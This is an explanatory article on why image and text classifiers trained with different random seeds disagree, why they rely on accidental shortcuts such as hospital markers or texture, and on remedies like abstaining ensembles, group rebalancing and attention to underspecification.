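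| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 points |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, a batch of 50 runs will typically include two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. These differences are still modest, and stress tests can expose larger ones. A network's accuracy on one kind of shifted data also did little to predict its accuracy on the others. The only noticeable correlation was between accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images. Jordan does not know why runs differ more on shifted data.

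### Outliers

An average and a standard deviation can hide an occasional very bad run. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) looked for such runs in 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. Of these experiments, 28 trained image classifiers and the rest trained models to forecast data such as traffic and electricity. The hardware and software were deterministic, so only the seed varied.

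Under a standard rule, a run is an outlier if its result falls outside the range containing the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times that range's width. Image classifiers trained from random weights averaged 1.0 low outlier and 0.86 high outliers per 100 runs. A bell curve would give about 0.35 of each, so the tails were somewhat heavier than a bell curve's. The forecasting models had more unusually poor runs, 2.83 per 100.

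Coakley and Gundersen consider these tails a serious concern for high-stakes uses. Their figures combine noise with real differences in quality, which the err/(2*n*) limit helps to separate. The last column below applies this limit to some of their results, using each network's average error and test set size. The number in a network's name is its number of layers.

| Network and dataset | Test images | Average accuracy | Measured standard deviation | Most that noise could cause |
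|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 91.19% | 0.22 points | 0.21 points |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 92.05% | 0.61 points | 0.20 points |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.56% | 0.17 points | 0.18 points |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 67.94% | 1.41 points | 0.40 points |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 81.00% | 1.78 points | 0.97 points |
| ResNet18, UC Merced (aerial photographs) | 420 | 91.30% | 0.93 points | 1.02 points |

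A standard deviation estimated from 100 runs is accurate only to within about 7%, so the 0.22 for ResNet20 is consistent with noise. On UC Merced, the best and worst runs were 5.24 points apart, but noise alone can explain a gap that wide because the test set has only 420 images.

ResNet56, by contrast, had a standard deviation on CIFAR-10 three times what noise could cause, and five of its 100 runs were low outliers. Some of these networks must really have been worse than others, even though the design and dataset were standard and training lasted 200 epochs. The 110-layer network had a learning-rate warm-up to help it converge, which may also have made its accuracy vary less, but the experiment did not test this.

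Neither average accuracy nor size reliably predicted how much an image classifier's accuracy would vary from run to run. ResNet56 was more accurate than ResNet20 but much less consistent. Longer training reduced the variation, as it did in Jordan's experiments. The gap between ResNet20's best and worst runs on CIFAR-10 shrank from 11.04 points after 10 epochs to 1.18 after 200. Someone training a classifier can't tell from one score whether the run was unlucky, but a few more runs will usually show what the pipeline normally achieves.

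### Steady accuracy, unsteady decisions

Accuracy is steady because differences on individual images largely cancel out, much as individual tosses do in the total number of heads from 10,000 coin tosses. Whether a network correctly labels the CIFAR-10 image that 36.2% of Jordan's networks got right depends on the seed, but the network's overall accuracy barely changes. Most images are easier, and nearly every run labels them correctly.

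In practice, two equally accurate networks disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong, though they could disagree on up to twice as many. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets, and Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied only the starting weights, the error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7%. When the networks saw different training images, the rates were 34.1% and 35.4%. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks fit the pattern too, with about 10% error and disagreement on 10.7% of images.

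Calibration explains why the disagreement rate matches the error rate. If a share *q* of runs call an image a cat and the rest call it a dog, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For a calibrated collection of networks, that is also the error rate on such images. The two rates are equal only on average. If every run gives an image the same wrong label, for example, the error rate on that image is 100% and the disagreement rate is zero.

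Jiang and colleagues proposed using the relation to estimate accuracy without labels by training two networks and counting how often they disagree on new inputs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate would be most useful. Checking the calibration requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge. The relation is safer as a rule of thumb for familiar data, where a classifier with 5% error will probably change about 5% of its answers when retrained with a new seed.

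### Conflicting diagnoses

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured predictive multiplicity in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 models on abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Each model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer.

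The share of test cases on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this kind of measure ambiguity. It is much higher than the disagreement rate between two models, because a case counts even if only one of the 50 models gives a different answer. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on only about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 10.6% of the ultrasounds. Half the ultrasound patients could therefore have received a different answer from some model in the group, but retraining a model once would typically change far fewer than half the answers.

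The ultrasound dataset is also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues describe their models as equally valid because almost none differed significantly in accuracy from the best in its group. With only 156 test images, however, a significance test can miss large differences. One architecture's accuracy varied by up to 16 points between runs. Another architecture had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, while noise alone could produce one of at most about 2.2, so some of its models were probably worse than others. A more sensitive test, which compares models case by case, found more differences. On abdominal CT scans, it distinguished one architecture's best model from all but 12% of the alternatives.

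Lockfisch and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same architecture and found that consistency rose where accuracy did. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much.

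Varying only the seed can understate how many people receive conflicting predictions, since a different sample of training data would also have changed some decisions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI law, recommends varying both the seed and the training sample to estimate this number.

Two models can also give the same answer by relying on different features. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) used a common method to estimate which features of an application most influenced a credit model's decision. On a small German credit dataset, models trained with different seeds shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. On a larger income dataset, they shared about four. An applicant who asks why their loan was refused could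 therefore get a different explanation after retraining, even if the decision stayed the same.

### Ensembles that can decline to answer

An ordinary ensemble reduces disagreement but still has to answer when its members are almost evenly split, and a few different members could then reverse the result. Black and colleagues let the ensemble abstain in such cases:

1. Train *n* models with different seeds.
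2. For each new case, count the votes for each label.
3. Compare the two leading labels with a statistical test that asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven.
4. If the probability is 5% or less, return the leading label. Otherwise, give no answer.

An ensemble of five models can never pass the test, even when it is unanimous, because five fair coins all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. With ten models, a 9–1 vote passes (2.1%) and an 8–2 vote fails (10.9%). With twenty, a 15–5 vote is enough. For any given case, the procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most runs would choose.

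Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. The second column below shows the share of test cases that single models trained with different seeds labeled differently. The other columns show how often the ensembles abstained.

| Dataset | Conflicts among single models | Abstentions, 10 models | Abstentions, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
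| Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Clothing images | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seizure detection | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Colorectal tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

No two ensembles with ten or more members gave different labels to the same test case on any of the datasets, though they could differ in which cases they left unlabeled. On German credit, which has only 800 examples, an ensemble of ten left almost a third of applicants unlabeled.

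Abstaining reduces accuracy only slightly because the declined cases were close to guesses. On the clothing images, an ordinary ensemble of ten was right 92.0% of the time. The abstaining ensemble answered 94.1% of cases and correctly labelled 88.8% of the total, which is 94.4% of those it answered. The gap between 92.0% and 88.8% means that the ordinary ensemble got only a little over half of the declined cases right. The bigger drawbacks are having to train and run ten or twenty models and needing people to decide the cases that the ensemble declines.

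Lockfisch and colleagues tried a stricter rule, under which an ensemble answers only if all its members agree. They measured how often two ten-model ensembles agreed with each other, and compared this with the agreement between two single models. Agreement was higher for the ensembles in 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. On abdominal CT scans with one architecture, for example, it rose from 95.9% to 97.5%. It was lower in two of the four ultrasound combinations, though a case doesn't count as agreement if the second ensemble declined to answer. When the ensembles answered, they were generally more accurate than single models.

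On the chest X-rays, some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. Abstaining when members disagree can't catch these errors, so a hospital that sent only the disputed scans to a radiologist would still miss them.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026) try to remove the conflicts between models instead of declining to answer. They correct training labels that none of the good models can predict, use separate validation data to fix models that are biased near a case, and adjust pairs of models where they disagree. A builder can then train one simpler model to reproduce the reconciled predictions, so there is no need to run a whole ensemble for every case.

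## Why do classifiers rely on accidental patterns in their training data?

A network can lower its training loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with the task. If most of the cows in a dataset stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the network can reduce its errors by learning to recognise grass. Researchers call this association between background and label a spurious correlation. The held-out test set has the same correlation, so the test score doesn't show whether the network is relying on it.

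Retraining with new seeds does not necessarily stop a classifier from relying on accidental patterns. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with ten seeds. On some images the networks consistently gave the same wrong label. This can happen when the background is typical of another class, for example when an aeroplane is pictured against the sea.

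### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

A program can exploit this difference without using any information about the lungs. If it assigns every X-ray in the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data a 10.3% probability of pneumonia, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.33. If it identifies the hospital and assigns 34.2% to Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% to NIH X-rays, the loss falls to 0.22.

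Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave 0.861, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

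A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were strong clues, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

To test whether the classifier relied on the hospital because disease rates differed, the team assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in every group had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

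| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform on images from familiar hospitals. Only the balanced group gave similar results at the familiar hospitals and in Indiana. The Indiana data included 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

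Even X-rays from a single hospital can contain accidental patterns that help a classifier predict disease. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

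Many early COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. They took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks trained on this data did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

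They then edited the images to find out what the networks were using. Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This result comes from a single pair of images, but heat maps of influential pixels also frequently highlighted the markers.

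Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, at both familiar and new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can score well at both without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might score well at every hospital but would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

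### Texture and wording

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reports a similar reliance in ordinary photographs. Given a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture, a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly go by shape. Elephant skin is a real feature of elephants, unlike a hospital's marker, which is accidental, but a classifier that relies on texture will fail on a statue or a drawing.

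For text classifiers, much of the evidence comes from a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences for the large training collections left unintended clues. In the MultiNLI collection, for example, a second sentence that contains a negation word such as "never" is more likely to contradict the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right about 53% of the time on MultiNLI and 67% on an older collection, SNLI. Guessing would be right about a third of the time on either collection.

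McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a stress test called HANS for another shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although it contains all the same words. BERT trained on MultiNLI did well on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs, but for most HANS pairs of this kind it wrongly answered that the first sentence implied the second. The size of the failure varies with the random seed.

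### When the proper feature would have been enough

A blurry X-ray may not be enough to make a diagnosis, so information about the hospital can improve a guess. But the cat's outline was clear, and a classifier could have relied on it alone. A small linear example shows why training may still produce a classifier that uses the accidental feature.

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The proper feature equals *y*, and the accidental feature equals *By* throughout the training data, where *B* is a positive number that sets its strength. The classifier computes a score

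*s* = *w*₁*y* + *w*₂*By*

and answers with the sign of *s*. The signed score *ys* is positive when the answer is right. Suppose training requires a signed score of at least 1, called the margin, so that *w*₁ + *Bw*₂ ≥ 1. The weights (1, 0) meet this requirement with the proper feature alone, but the smallest weights that meet it, measured by *w*₁² + *w*₂², are

(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, *B*)/(1 + *B*²)

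The classifier uses both features and gives more weight to the stronger one. If the accidental feature now reverses, as when a cow stands on sand, the signed score becomes

(1 − *B*²)/(1 + *B*²)

With *B* = 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4 and the signed score after the reversal is −0.6, so the classifier gives the wrong answer even though the proper feature still predicts the label perfectly. With *B* = 0.5, the signed score is +0.6, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

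Gradient descent reaches this solution even when the loss doesn't penalize large weights. Each training example pushes the weights in the direction (1, *B*), so weights that start at zero always stay in that proportion.

### Why a few counterexamples may not help

In this example, a single counterexample in the training data would change the ideal answer. If one cow stands on sand, the classifier must also satisfy *w*₁ − *Bw*₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet both requirements are (1, 0). Real datasets do contain cows on sand, yet classifiers trained on them still rely on the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identified two causes.

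One is that training stops before it reaches the ideal answer. Let a share *p* of the examples have the usual background, take *B* = 1, and use the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy:

*L* = *p* e^−(*w*₁ + *w*₂) + (1 − *p*) e^−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

At first the usual cases outnumber the counterexamples and push *w*₂ up. The two effects cancel when *w*₂ = ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 1.47 if 95% of the examples have the usual background. From then on, only *w*₁ grows, logarithmically with training time. The accidental feature's relative influence fades, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

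Nagarajan and colleagues tested for this effect in neural networks by making two copies of each image, one with an added pattern that matched the label and one with a pattern that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained with these duplicates relied more on the pattern, even though the duplicates contained no new information.

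The other cause remains even if training continues forever. Fitting many varied examples with the proper features takes larger weights than fitting a few. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the many usual cases and the proper features only for the few exceptions. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions divided by the size needed to fit everything, in both cases without using the background. For *B* = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√*r*. If *r* is 0.04, this weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the signed score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that only just met the margin of 1.

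Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours solutions that require less memorisation, and prove this for a simplified linear model. Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird photographs have the expected background and 50 do not, and that the bird is hard to identify in 100 of the 1,000. A large network can fit all the photographs by relying on the background and memorising the 50 exceptions. If it relied on the bird, it would have to memorise about 100, so by their argument training favours relying on the background.

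Their experiments used two datasets common in this research. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and few of those with blond hair are men. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Each combination of label and accidental feature forms a group, such as blond men or water birds on land.

Giving more weight to the rare groups worked only for small networks. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network but exceeded 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image, even though their average error was lower. Once a network has memorised the blond men in the training set, its loss on them is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by a large weight has little effect.

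However, using a smaller network does not always help. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size they tested performed poorly on their worst group. DeGrave and colleagues, who also trained without such weights, tried simpler models on the COVID-19 data and found that performance dropped just as much at new hospitals.

### Balancing the groups

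Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images from the larger groups in the CelebA training set until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small network trained on all the images with extra weights had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. In the bird example, balancing the groups would leave 50 photographs with the expected background and 50 without. A network that relied on the background would still have to memorise 50 photographs, while one that relied on the bird would have to memorise only about 10.

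Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the data but minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss:

minimise over *w* the largest *L*ᵍ(*w*)

where *L*ᵍ is the average loss on group *g*. In practice, the procedure raises the weight of groups with high losses as training proceeds. It has the same weakness as fixed weights, because a network that memorises every example has a low training loss on every group. It therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping to limit memorisation.

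Last-layer retraining takes much less computation. The premise is that the network has learned the proper features and only its final layer, which combines the features into scores, gives too much weight to the accidental ones. The builder freezes everything else and retrains the final layer on held-out examples. In the original version, called deep feature reweighting, these examples include equal numbers from every group.

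Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, varying the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones. Retraining generally helped only when the held-out examples were better balanced than the original training data. The earlier gains came mostly from hidden forms of balancing, such as giving each class equal weight. If most of the rare group belongs to the rarer class, as blond men do in CelebA, balancing the classes also makes that group less rare. Class balancing doesn't help on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. Ordinary training on that dataset beat every version of last-layer retraining that balanced only the classes.

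The remedies differ in how much the builder has to know in advance.

| Remedy | What the builder must know |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation example |
| Discarding examples from larger groups | The group of every training example |
| Last-layer retraining with balanced groups | The group of each held-out example |
| Balancing the classes | Only the ordinary labels |
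| Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong | No groups during training |
| Augmentation that disrupts the shortcut | Which feature is accidental, or an expert who can judge altered examples |

The methods in the lower rows require less, but builders often still use group labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method used worst-group accuracy to select the final network, including those that trained without group labels.

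Group labels for the validation set alone may be enough when there are plenty of examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses these labels to weight each training example separately. On Waterbirds and CelebA, its method had the highest worst-group accuracy among methods given the same information, and it matched or beat several that needed group labels for the whole training set.

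### When counterexamples are scarce

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the remedies under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with an accidental feature that matched the label 98% of the time. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Ordinary training often produced classifiers that reached 100% accuracy on the training set but misclassified nearly all new images from the rare groups.

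They also tested a form of augmentation called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. Use an image generator to alter each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Ask an expert whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

For example, if darkening a watermark makes the classifier output "smiling", the expert sees that the face has not changed, and the altered image becomes a new counterexample. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the other methods had correct group labels.

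| Task and accidental feature | No remedy | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smile; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

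Without a remedy, the networks failed most completely when the accidental feature was simple, such as background brightness, and less completely when it was more complex, such as gender. This fits other evidence that networks tend to learn simple features first.

The comparison favours the counterfactual method in some respects. Bender helped develop it, and the "expert" was a network trained on balanced data, so the method had information the others lacked. Last-layer retraining had only 32 images in most tests, taken from the original training set instead of held-out data. It did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images. The counterfactual method was also unreliable. In a second version of the cancer dataset, with only one rare group, the method reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

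If a rare group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the builder has little basis for choosing between versions of a network. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but this failed for gender, and in the worst case only 20% of a rare group's labels were correct. When group DRO used labels found this way on the second cancer dataset, its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network.

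Developers can reduce a classifier's reliance on a feature by disrupting that feature throughout the training set, but only if they already know which feature to disrupt. Geirhos and Michaelis used Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that repaints the photographs in the styles of paintings so that texture no longer indicates the category. The same 50-layer architecture that had relied on texture learned to rely on shape when trained on these images.

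Good worst-group accuracy also does not prove the shortcut is gone. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that the earlier layers may still represent the accidental feature. Last-layer retraining does not change those layers, so later fine-tuning on unbalanced data could make the classifier rely on the feature again.

Collecting better data avoids some of these difficulties. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify possible shortcuts before training. Drawing both kinds of case from the same region is not enough. When their team trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, performance still fell sharply on X-rays from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital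 and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

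## Why can models with the same test score behave differently in new conditions?

Many different rules can score equally well on a held-out test set but perform differently when conditions change. Random factors in training, such as the seed, affect which rule a network learns. In one experiment, fifty image networks that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated copies of those photographs.

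*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is similarly underspecified because it has many solutions and no basis for preferring one. Underspecification is harmless as long as those models also behave alike in use.

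### Failing alike or failing differently

A more familiar explanation for failure in new conditions is a mismatch between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis, and a network that ignored it would have scored lower on the test set. Every well-trained network should therefore learn to use the ink and fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

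In an underspecified pipeline, a network that had learned the right rule would score as well as the others, so it could not be identified from the test results. In new conditions, networks from different training runs fail in different ways, and some may hardly fail at all.

Correcting a mismatch tends to lower the test score, because the correction removes a clue that works on the training source. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, a builder can add a requirement without losing accuracy. In a preliminary example from D'Amour and colleagues, a network predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Time of day partly reflects hospital routine, such as when nurses draw blood, and removing it from the inputs did not change the network's test performance.

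### An epidemic with two explanations

Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknown numbers. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others per day, and people stay infectious for *D* days on average. With *S* susceptible and *I* infected people in a population of *N*,

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

Early on, *S* is almost equal to *N*, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day. Case counts from the first weeks reveal this difference but not β and *D* separately. Two quite different diseases can therefore look the same:

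| | Longer illness | Shorter illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 0.30 per day | 0.45 per day |
| Infectious period, *D* | 10 days | 4 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/*D* | 0.20 per day | 0.20 per day |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 12% |

If one person in 100,000 is infected at the start, both diseases reach about 55 per 100,000 after 20 days, since e^(0.20 × 20) ≈ 55. The curves separate only when susceptible people begin to run out. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(β*D*), and the infected share at that moment is

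1 − (1 + ln β*D*)/(β*D*)

The product β*D* is 3 for the longer illness and 1.8 for the shorter one, which gives the peaks in the table.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early case counts by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial guess for *D*. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus. If the measurements show that *D* is 10 days, only β = 0.30 fits the case counts.

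### Equal error, different weak directions

Large neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so the data leave far more undecided than in the epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network for which they could calculate the consequences exactly:

*f*(*x*) = θ · σ(*Wx*)

The first layer's weights, *W*, are random and stay fixed. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and training adjusts only the final weights, θ. If there are more neurons than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and training finds the smallest one.

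For very large networks and datasets, two independent draws of *W* give the same test error, but the two networks' errors have almost nothing in common. For each network, adding a particular small shift to every input roughly triples its error, but the same shift barely affects a network with a different *W*.

As a toy example, suppose the right answer is *x*₁, and all inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Network A computes *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and network B computes *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₃. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. If every *x*₂ rises by 2, A's error becomes 0.01 × (1 + 2²) = 0.05 and B's stays at 0.01.

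In the analysis, someone who knew one network's weights designed the shift to target that network. Ordinary changes, such as a new camera or different weather, don't target any network, so only experiments can show whether they also make models with the same test score behave differently.

One such experiment used linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so any one variant in a cluster can represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models by varying which variants they chose. The models performed about equally well on British people, like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. A model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

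### Fifty image networks

For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues followed the same procedure each time:

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed.
2. Confirm that the models have nearly equal held-out scores.
3. Run all of them on stress tests that matter for the application.
4. Check whether the results vary more than the held-out scores do, whether the held-out scores predict them, and whether the variation exceeds chance.

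They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. One stress test was ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet validation images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The damaged images are at the benchmark's highest severity level.

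| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If errors on 50,000 images are independent, chance can produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.22 percentage points. The ResNet-50s varied more than that on pixelated images, so some really were better than others at recognising them. Chance could account for most of the variation on the brightness test. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images did not noticeably predict accuracy on the damaged ones.

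The spread on ObjectNet is small in absolute terms, but D'Amour and colleagues found that if errors fell at random among the networks, a spread that large would occur only about 0.2% of the time for ResNet-50. The spread on ordinary ImageNet images would occur 20% of the time. This agrees with Jordan's finding that underlying accuracy varies more on shifted data.

Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. ObjectNet is much harder, and the error rate also roughly tripled, from 24% to 74%. The disagreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that the networks learned rules of different quality. The accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence of that.

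### Medical images

The medical experiments are closer to real use but much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a difference that large would arise by chance 0.7% of the time, according to a statistical test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one.

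Only 287 test images came from the new camera, and a standard deviation estimated from ten networks is uncertain by about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that the networks differed on this camera, but it can't show how much networks typically differ on new equipment.

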